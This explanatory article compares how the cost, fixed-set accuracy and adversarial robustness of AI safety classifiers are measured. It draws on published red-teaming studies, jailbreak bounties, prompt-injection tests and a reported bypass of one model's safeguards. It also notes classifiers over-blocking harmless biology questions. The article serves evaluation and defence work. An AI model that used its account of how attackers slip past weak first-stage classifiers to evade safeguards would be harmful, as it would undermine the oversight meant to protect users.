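# Cost, accuracy and adversarial robustness of AI safety classifiers: how to measure and report each separately

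## What a safety classifier does and what is claimed for it

A safety classifier, also called a detector or guardrail, is a model or rule that labels a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, so that the system around it can block what it flags. AI developers run classifiers alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, to stop people from getting help with things like weapons or cyberattacks. They also train the models to refuse such requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current training techniques are not robust enough to rely on alone, in the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A classifier adds a check that works whether or not the main model refuses.

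Developers claim that these classifiers are cheap to run, accurate, and able to withstand attempts to get past them. A hypothetical announcement might read, "Our detector is 99% accurate, adds under 1% to costs and protects against jailbreaks." A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get help that its safeguards should prevent. All three claims could be true, but each would need its own evidence, and what counts as evidence depends on what the classifier does.

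### Where a classifier sits and what happens when it fires

An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the main model answers. Kramár and colleagues built one to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. An output classifier reads the answer. Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so a check that ran only on the finished answer would be too late to stop the user from seeing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that produces a new score at every token (a word fragment, the unit in which a language model reads and writes). When the score passes a set limit, the system stops the answer mid-sentence.

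An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt that led to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adopted this design at Anthropic because some answers look harmless until they are read with the question. In their tests, human attackers found less than half as many serious bypasses per query against the exchange classifier as against separate input and output classifiers, but the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

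When a classifier flags content, the system can refuse to answer or respond in another way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that if a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. The notice matters to users. For requests about training advanced AI models, Anthropic at first lowered the quality of Fable 5's answers without telling anyone, then reversed course within days after a backlash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that ChatGPT will remove a conversation flagged for sexual content involving children and pause the user's access for 24 hours. The same article describes an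 image classifier whose scores help human reviewers decide which images to examine first, but which doesn't block images itself.

Flagging and blocking are separate steps, and either can fail. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, the classifier flagged the harmful content, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through afterwards, so an attacker seemed to have beaten the system completely.

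### The main kinds

A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model that its developer has trained further on labelled examples for this one job. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that separate permitted from restricted content. They then used a language model to write harmful and harmless examples based on the rules, and trained the classifier on those examples.

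A general-purpose model can do the same work without special training. The developer gives it instructions and the text to check, and it returns a verdict. This is easy to set up, but Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every request with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost.

An activation probe is far smaller than a classifier made from a language model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe uses these as input instead of the words. The simplest probes multiply each number by a learned weight, add up the products and convert the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own small calculation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper than language-model classifiers.

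A cascade pairs a classifier that uses little compute with one that uses more. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a model roughly three times the size, which decided whether to block it. Kramár and colleagues relied on a probe when its score was very high or very low and used a language model for the uncertain 8% in between. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although they warn that the error bars are wide. If the detector in the invented announcement really adds under 1% to costs, it is probably a probe or a cascade that starts with one.

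### Scores, thresholds and labels

Most classifiers give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through.

Developers strike this balance differently. Kramár and colleagues gave false positives the most weight when choosing their thresholds. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead deliberately blocked a band of requests that were probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic reported that the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. Understanding AI cited the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic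 later moved the boundary, after which far fewer harmless biology questions triggered the classifier.

Somebody also has to decide what "harmful" means. This is hard in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It aims to block all malware development. It also expects to block penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a client's systems with permission, until it can better limit access to people it can trust. Scanning publicly accessible systems falls into a lower-risk group, much of which the classifiers still block, and ordinary debugging should pass. A detector that is "99% accurate" agreed with the labels somebody chose on 99% of the test requests. Another developer might draw these lines elsewhere, and the same detector would then get a different accuracy score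 on the same requests.

### The people on the other side

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which mostly get a probably harmless request through the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Researchers define "universal" differently. Sharma and colleagues require a method that works on the vast majority of queries in a domain, while Cunningham and colleagues refer to a majority. The invented announcement's promise to protect against jailbreaks could refer to any of these.

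Prompt injection is a separate threat from jailbreaks, because the attacker is someone other than the user. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. There is no particular reason to expect a detector trained to recognise requests for weapons advice to catch a hidden instruction to forward someone's mail, so a customer can infer little about prompt injection from a good result against jailbreaks.

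Developers test how well a system resists either threat by red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat its safeguards. Red-teamers include employees, outside specialists, and members of the public who compete for a reward.

### Three questions behind one announcement

The invented announcement combines claims about what the detector costs to run, how often it is right on examples chosen beforehand, and how often someone who studies it can get past it.

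The company could measure the detector's cost by serving the same traffic with and without it and comparing the computing bills. Sharma and colleagues made a similar measurement, reporting that their 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to computation. Cunningham and colleagues later built a system that uses less than one-fortieth of the computation of their own exchange classifier, so a very low figure is no longer surprising.

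To check the accuracy clause, the company needs a fixed test set, meaning labelled examples that it assembles before the test and does not change in response to the detector's outputs. It runs the detector on these examples and counts how many the detector labels correctly. A result of 99% would support the clause for traffic that resembles the test set, but a single percentage does not separate missed attacks from false alarms.

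Testing the jailbreak clause requires an attacker. Sharma and colleagues recruited 405 participants through HackerOne, a platform on which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants tried to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because they could see each response and revise their next attempt, they were adaptive attackers, a term that also covers programs that do the same. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, no participant got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, although the guarded model did release some harmful information.

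Neither the cost test nor the accuracy test can replace the robustness test. A detector that never flagged anything would score well on cost. An accuracy test is more relevant, but it counts errors on inputs that nobody had adjusted to this detector. Suppose the detector in the announcement missed ten of the 1,000 harmful prompts in its test set. A determined attacker would keep rewording a request until one version got through, rather than pick prompts at random from that set, and could then use that version again. How long this takes depends on how hard the detector's gaps are to find, which a score of 99% does not measure.

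Google DeepMind's probes are inexpensive and accurate but not adversarially robust. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as classifiers made from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at a tiny fraction of the cost. They also report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. The probes are still useful, and Google has put probes informed by this work into production.

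A fixed test set of jailbreaks measures accuracy rather than robustness, because the attempts do not change in response to a refusal. Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test on jailbreak attempts that they had held out from training, and the system refused over 95% of them with classifiers and 14% without. That is good evidence that the classifiers generalise to attacks they were not trained on, but it is still accuracy on a fixed set. The launch of Fable 5 produced evidence of both accuracy and robustness. An outside partner found that the model complied with no harmful single-message cyber requests, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing window. That falls short of finding one, and a separate public search of more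 than 1,000 hours had found none. Still, the result on the 30 known techniques gave no reason to expect the institute's progress.

All three answers also have to be about the same detector. In Sharma and colleagues' paper, the 3,000 hours of attacks targeted a prototype that refused far too many ordinary requests to be practical, while the cost figure and the 95% came from a later, more usable version. Sharma and colleagues say so openly, but someone summarizing the paper carelessly could combine the numbers and describe a system that nobody tested as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues report cost, refusals and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming for one final system, so their three claims are easier to read together.

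### Who needs to tell the claims apart

A developer choosing a defence may accept a probe that takes little compute but has uncertain robustness if other safeguards back it up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining blocking safeguards with model training, isolated test environments and monitoring. If the probe is the only barrier, the developer needs results from tests against adaptive attackers. The same goes for companies that build products on another developer's model and add their own classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, thinks such measures may also be relevant to these companies.

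Buyers mostly see comparisons that others have made. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares products for business customers on safety performance, cost and latency, the delay that a check adds. "Safety performance" could mean accuracy on fixed examples or resistance to attack, and a buyer should ask which. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) write from experience that organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they cannot evaluate how well the tools perform or work out how to integrate them.

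Outside evaluators need to report what they tested as well as how they tested it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' services, so the scores can reflect any classifiers running there. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. A low score for an open-weight model therefore doesn't measure the performance of a product that adds a classifier to it.

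For governments, the difference can decide whether a model stays on the market. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It argued that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30. The 99% figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so an official would be wrong to read it as the share of all jailbreaks that Fable 5 could withstand.

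## Computational cost

In the invented announcement, the company claims that the detector "adds under 1% to costs" but doesn't specify which cost it counted or what it compared that cost with. A detector's cost can be low on one measure and high on another.

### What a developer can count

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Researchers count operations per token, which lets them compare designs without knowing what the chips cost or how busy they are. The count leaves out time spent moving data. While training probes, Cunningham and colleagues found that fetching stored activations was so slow that it was better to recompute them each time, even though this took more operations.

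Whoever pays the bill will care more about the detector's cost as a percentage of the guarded model's running cost, which depends on both models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for its newest system on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, although the company tested the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same classifier adds a larger percentage when the guarded model is cheaper to run. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%.

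A detector that needs more computation doesn't always add more delay. A small separate classifier can read the prompt at the same time as the guarded model, so it need not delay the first word of the answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried retraining only the last layer of the guarded model to act as a classifier. That took much less computation than their larger separate classifiers, but it could delay the answer because the guarded model had to process an extra question at the end of each prompt. When the detector checks the answer instead of the prompt, probes add less delay, because a probe can score each token as the guarded model writes it, while a separate classifier runs at least one step behind.

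Reports should give separate figures for memory use and training compute. A probe that scores an answer as it appears needs very little memory. Cunningham and colleagues smooth its scores with a running average that stores one number between tokens. A separate language model has to keep in memory all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Developers pay for training once rather than with every request, but it can still be expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that including very long prompts made probe training 22 times more expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory.

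### Cheaper than what?

The 40-fold saving reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is relative to the exchange classifier, which had the highest computational cost of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. They also give each system's cost relative to their previous generation. The last column below divides each of those costs by 3.5, the final system's cost.

| System | Cost (previous generation = 100) | Cost as a multiple of the final system's |
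|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 29 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 43 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 8 |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 3.5 | 1 |

Anthropic could truthfully say that the final system uses 43, 29 or 8 times less compute. The paper also reports a 100-fold reduction, but that figure is for an experimental combination of a probe and a small classifier. It compares the combination with running the small classifier on every exchange, and it was measured on a fixed set of exchanges.

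Only part of the 40-fold reduction in computation comes from the design. A newer underlying model and more efficient software had already cut computation to about a third of its original level before the researchers added a first stage. A company whose classifier already runs on up-to-date software shouldn't expect that part of the reduction.

### Why a probe costs so little

Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for each token. If the model has L layers with d activations each, a linear probe that reads them all does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × L × d operations per token. A separate language model with N parameters needs about 2 × N operations per token, a rule of thumb that ignores the extra computation that long texts require.

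Cunningham and colleagues apply both formulas to Gemma 3, a family of Google models. For a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version, they assume 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, which gives about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

The assumptions behind the published estimate don't match Google's specifications. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists the structure of the 27-billion-parameter model, which has 62 layers and 5,376 activations per layer. With those numbers, the probe needs about 667,000 operations, nearly 1.8 times the published estimate. The separate classifier still needs about 12,000 times as many, so the error doesn't affect the argument. By the same rule of thumb, the guarded model needs about 54 billion operations per token. The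 probe would add roughly 0.001% to that computation, and the separate classifier about 15%.

This arithmetic leaves out the computation needed to produce the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also leaves it out of its experiments, assuming that the monitored model is already answering users. But a company that uses a model through its developer's service usually sees only text. To use a probe, it would have to run a second model just to get activations, and the total would have to include all of that model's computation.

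Some probes also require extra computation from the guarded model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested one that reads the model's activations after an added question about whether the prompt is harmful. They put its compute at 3% of the guarded model's, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary probe. The 0.1% is illustrative because the true figure depends on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential.

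### The cost of a cascade

If c1 and c2 are the costs of running a cascade's first and second stages on one exchange, and p is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates, the average cost per exchange is

C = c1 + p × c2

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula and measure p only on harmless requests, because they assume harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic. The amount of compute therefore depends largely on how often the first stage flags a harmless request.

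Suppose the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per input. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about one-third as much and escalated about 10% of traffic. C is then 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, the same share that they report, because the smaller model processes all the traffic.

Replacing that model with a probe removes most of the computation. The probe's own computation is negligible, and it escalated about 5.5% of exchanges during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. C therefore falls to about 0.055, roughly one-eighth of 0.433, which again agrees with the paper. Most of the reduction comes from the first stage's negligible computation, and less from the lower escalation rate. A probe that still escalated 10% of exchanges would have reduced C to 0.1.

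The formula fits another of their results less well. It predicts that the first cascade costs 43% as much as running its second stage on everything. They report that the updated second stage alone cut the exchange classifier's cost 3-fold and the whole cascade cut it 5.4-fold, which implies that the cascade costs about 56% as much as the second stage alone. Rounding could explain part of the gap, and a real system may have running costs that the formula leaves out.

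All these savings depend on the traffic. If the first cascade escalated every exchange, its compute use would rise to 1.33, three times its normal figure and more than the second stage uses alone. It saves compute only while p stays below 1 − c1/c2, which is two-thirds in this case. The version with a probe would never use much more compute than its second stage, but its use could still rise 18-fold, from 0.055 to 1. A company that measured its "under 1%" on ordinary chat might find the figure much higher for customers who work in biology, or during a burst of borderline requests.

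### What the saving can cost in errors

In a simple cascade, the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage escalates, and the rest go through. Suppose the first stage misses 2% of harmful exchanges and the second stage misses 3% of those that reach it. Out of 10,000 harmful exchanges, the first stage misses 200 and escalates 9,800, and the second stage misses 294 of those. The cascade therefore misses 494, or 4.94%.

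The company has to measure the second stage's 3% miss rate on exchanges that the first stage escalated. If it measured that rate on all exchanges instead, the cascade's miss rate could be anywhere from 3% to 5%. It would be 3% if the first stage missed only exchanges that the second would also miss, and 5% if the two stages never missed the same exchange. Testing the whole cascade is safer than combining two separate scores.

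A cascade can also wrongly block fewer harmless requests, because both stages have to flag a request before the system blocks it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some cascades slightly outperformed the strongest single classifier on their fixed test set. They warn that the gain may disappear against an attacker who finds prompts that reliably get past the weaker first stage, since the stronger model never sees those prompts. If an attacker raised the first stage's miss rate from 2% to 50%, the cascade would miss half of the attacks even if its second stage were perfect.

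Developers can reduce this risk by escalating more often, which uses more compute. For their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming. Their final system also used the probe's score in the last decision, weighting it slightly more than the second-stage classifier's score.

### Whether more computation buys robustness

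Using too little compute on the first stage may weaken a detector, but the evidence is mixed on whether using more compute strengthens it. Most of that evidence comes from models that answer users, not from separate classifiers.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters as classifiers for six tasks. They then ran automated attacks that altered each text to try to make the classifier mislabel it. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against one classifier than against another less than one-fiftieth its size. These weaknesses would have been hard to predict from accuracy, because before the attack even the smallest spam classifier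 was right 98% of the time, compared with 99% for the largest.

Howe and colleagues also used compute for adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier and trains it on the results. This helped, but when attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker gained more at every model size they studied. They think much larger models might eventually reverse this.

Measured robustness can also vary with the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared chat models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One attack needed 20 times as much computation to break the largest model as the smallest, while another needed 2.8 times as much. The attacks' success rates were similar across model sizes.

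Another way to use more compute is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They report that longer reasoning often drove the attack success rate towards zero on tasks with an unambiguous right answer. In one such task, a web page contained hidden instructions to output a particular word.

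Longer reasoning did little to stop requests for harmful information. The attacker was a program that could revise its request up to 25 times, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, since the attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request and was credited with a success for getting an answer that OpenAI's policies might allow. This is the less encouraging part of the study for anyone building a safety classifier, because much of a classifier's job is sorting such ambiguous requests.

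In one experiment, 40 human red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The average stayed around 16 at the three levels in between, so extra computation made no visible difference within that range. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts.

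Later work found similar limits in other models. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the reasoning allowance of 12 open-source models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model's resistance to prompt injection rose from about 35% to 75%, but another model refused about 70% of harmful requests at every allowance. Both results come from fixed test sets.

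Wu and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced robustness when they assumed that the attacker could read it. If each token of reasoning has at least a small probability q of revealing something harmful, the probability that at least one of L tokens does so is at least 1 − (1 − q)^L, which approaches 1 as L grows. When the researchers counted harmful content in the reasoning as a failure, one model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning allowance increased.

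*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a possible reason why results differ so much between models. Its experiments suggest that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example because its training included similar attacks. If so, a developer with a weak detector would gain the least from running it for longer.

In Anthropic's systems, too, more computation didn't always come with more robustness. Moving to the exchange classifier, which used more computation, improved robustness, but red-teamers found even fewer serious bypasses per query in the final system, which used the least computation of the four. The designs, the guarded models and some of the test questions also changed between systems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of computation. A developer who claims that extra computation makes a detector more robust should test the same detector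 at several levels of computation, with attackers who don't know which level they are facing.

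## Classification accuracy on a fixed set of examples

The invented announcement calls the detector "99% accurate". The meaning of that figure depends on which errors the tester counts and which examples are in the fixed test set.

### Counting errors

A classifier can flag a harmful example (a true positive, TP) or let it through (a false negative, FN). It can also flag a harmless example (a false positive, FP) or let it through (a true negative, TN). The usual measures are ratios calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

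| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless examples flagged |
| Miss rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of harmful examples let through |
| Recall, or detection rate | TP / (FN + TP) | Share of harmful examples flagged |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged examples that are harmful |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | Share of all examples labelled correctly |

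Adding more harmless examples of the same kind to a test set barely affects recall or the false-positive rate, but it can greatly change precision and accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. About 65% of the prompts were harmful. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, flagging 82.0% of the harmful prompts and passing 91.2% of the harmless ones. A community version of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guardrail models, had the lowest, 38.0%. It passed 99.4% of the harmless prompts but flagged only 4.5% of the harmful ones.

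If only 1% of the prompts had been harmful, the same error rates would have put the community model first of the ten, with an accuracy of 98.5%, even though it misses nearly every harmful prompt. Qwen3Guard-8B would have scored 91.1%.

Some responses don't fit any of the four counts. Two of Young's guardrail models answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Testers should report whether they count such responses as misses, count them as flags or leave them out.

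### When harmful requests are rare

In ordinary traffic, harmful requests may be much rarer than 1%. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and that a detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On average, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

The detector flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges and about 10 harmful ones, so its precision is 9.9 / 1,009.9, or just under 1%. Its accuracy is 99.9%. A classifier that flags nothing has a higher accuracy, 99.999%, because it is right about all 999,990 harmless exchanges, even though it misses every harmful one.

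If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For half of the flags to be correct in this example, F would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 harmless exchanges. But on a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, the original detector would flag 990 harmful examples and 1 harmless example, for a precision of 99.9%. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that guardrail models have much higher precision than recall, but this result holds for the mix of examples in its dataset and is no reason to expect few false alarms in real traffic.

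Whether 1% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Flags this imprecise would be a poor basis for suspending accounts, but they could be fine as the first stage of a cascade. If the second stage wrongly flagged 1% of the 1,000 harmless exchanges and caught all the harmful ones, about half of the final flags would be correct.

Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. As a rule of thumb, if a classifier makes no errors on n examples, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A company that claims a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% therefore needs to test about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. Published tests often use far fewer. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 detectors from 17 developers. On plain requests, a version of Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 94.9% of the harmful prompts and none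 of the harmless ones. But the test had only 300 harmless prompts, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges. The harmless prompts were also chosen to be unambiguous, while real users ask plenty of borderline questions.

### Comparing classifiers at the same false-positive rate

A developer can raise any classifier's recall to 100% by lowering the threshold until it flags everything, so a recall figure means little without the matching false-positive rate. In Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the commercial detector Lakera Guard had the highest recall, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the researchers simply asked for a verdict, caught 90.5% of the jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless prompts. Few companies would choose Lakera Guard for this job on those numbers,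 despite its higher recall.

To compare classifiers fairly, the tester sets each one's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of a set of harmless examples, say 0.1%. The tester then compares their recall on harmful examples and checks their false-positive rates on harmless examples that weren't used to set the thresholds. If a product returns only a verdict and no score, the tester can't adjust its threshold, but can still report both rates, and can call one product better only if it does at least as well on both and better on one. On prompt injection, PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a rate of 14.4%, so neither is better on both measures. On a million harmless inputs like those in the test, PIGuard would raise about 3,000 false alarms and Lakera Guard about 144,000.

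Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

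The AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, including rates that no developer would accept. Suppose classifier A scores half of the harmful examples above every harmless one, but scores the other half no differently from harmless examples. Its recall rises in a straight line from 50% to 100% as the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 100%, so its AUROC is 0.75. Classifier B's recall rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% as the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 50%, then stays at 100%, so its AUROC is also 0.75. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, A catches about 50% of the harmful examples and B catches 0.2%. A developer who has to keep false alarms rare should ask for recall at a stated low false-positive rate and treat the AUROC as supplementary at most.

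### Three kinds of fixed test

Even recall and the false-positive rate apply only to the kind of examples tested. The easiest test for a classifier uses examples like its training data. Developers usually get these by holding back part of the data they collected or generated for training. The result shows whether the classifier generalizes beyond the specific examples it was trained on, but real users may write differently from the people or models that wrote the training data.

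A harder test uses examples from a different distribution, meaning a different source or style, such as longer texts, other languages, or conversations with several turns. These examples don't need to be adversarial. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which adds relevant documents to the user's prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested how added documents affect guardrail models that check prompts. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and in 3% to 24% depending on the model. About 72% of the changes were from a correct verdict to a wrong one. A detector that scores well on short prompts could therefore become noticeably less accurate when a company connects it to its document search.

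Spelling can affect a classifier's accuracy as much as length can. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) tested 15 models on 100 very unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded of the models, missed 1% of the unsafe prompts as originally written. With one typo in each keyword, it missed between 6% and 13%, depending on the kind of typo. IBM's Granite Guardian models still caught nearly all of the unsafe prompts, but one of them flagged 40% to 62% of the safe prompts with typos, up from 3% without. A test with only unsafe prompts would have made that model look robust to typos, even though typos often caused it to flag safe prompts.

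The instructions given to a classifier can also change its measured accuracy. Young ran the same prompts through Google's ShieldGemma-2B with seven instruction templates, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the range was only one percentage point.

Many tests don't cover these shifts. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues observe in *Guarding the Guardrails* that existing defences typically focus on single-turn attacks and lack coverage across languages. The tests by Young and by Bassani and Sanchez have the same limits, since both used single English prompts. A company whose customers have long conversations in Turkish would need to run its own tests.

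Another kind of fixed test uses recorded attacks, which are jailbreaks or prompt injections that someone wrote earlier, usually to get past a different system. These can be much harder to classify than plain requests. Before comparing classifiers on them, a tester has to consider whether any of the classifiers were trained on them.

### Test-set contamination

Contamination occurs when test examples, or close copies of them, get into a classifier's training data. The classifier can then score well by recognising those texts, and the score overstates how well it will do on new ones. Collections of jailbreaks are easy to download, and developers rarely publish their training data, so an outsider usually can't rule out contamination.

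Young compared accuracy on about 1,300 prompts from public sources with accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young reports substantial drops for all the models, but about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A model that flags very few prompts would therefore score worse on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both. The ranges below estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught, based on the published totals, and allow for every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

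| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drops for Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B are real and large. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts, because the model flagged roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets.

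Even a real drop doesn't prove contamination, as Young acknowledges. The new prompts differed in style, with requests presented as business or research questions, and may have been harder. Their labels are also more open to dispute. One of Young's examples is the question of what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many people would call it harmless.

Bassani and Sanchez came closer to isolating the effect by rewording a published jailbreak that Granite Guardian models almost always caught, while keeping its logic. They counted a prompt as missed if any of five versions of the attack got through. The highest miss rate among the four Granite models rose from 2% to 98%, and the lowest rose from 0% to 29%. The researchers conclude that these models may have seen the original attack or similar ones in training. However, the rewording also raised the miss rates of most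 of the other models, so part of the increase may have occurred because the new version is a better attack.

A test set can also favour one classifier even if it contains none of that classifier's training data. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model came first by a wide margin, with a score of about 97%. The researchers had generated part of the test set with another Mistral model. When they had a different company's model paraphrase those examples, the small model's score fell to 94%, and no other detector's score changed much. They suspect that it had been picking up statistical traces of the other Mistral model in the text.

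Keeping a test set private reduces the risk of contamination, but outsiders then have to trust labels they cannot inspect. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the online summary of BELLS (the predecessor of *BELLS-O*), explains that most of the data was withheld to prevent both misuse and gaming of the benchmark.

### Why recorded attacks measure accuracy

The share of recorded attacks that get past a classifier is a miss rate on a fixed set, because the attacks don't change when the classifier flags them. This is true even when a paper calls the share an attack success rate and presents it as a measure of robustness. Bassani and Sanchez say they treat attack success rate and miss rate as the same thing.

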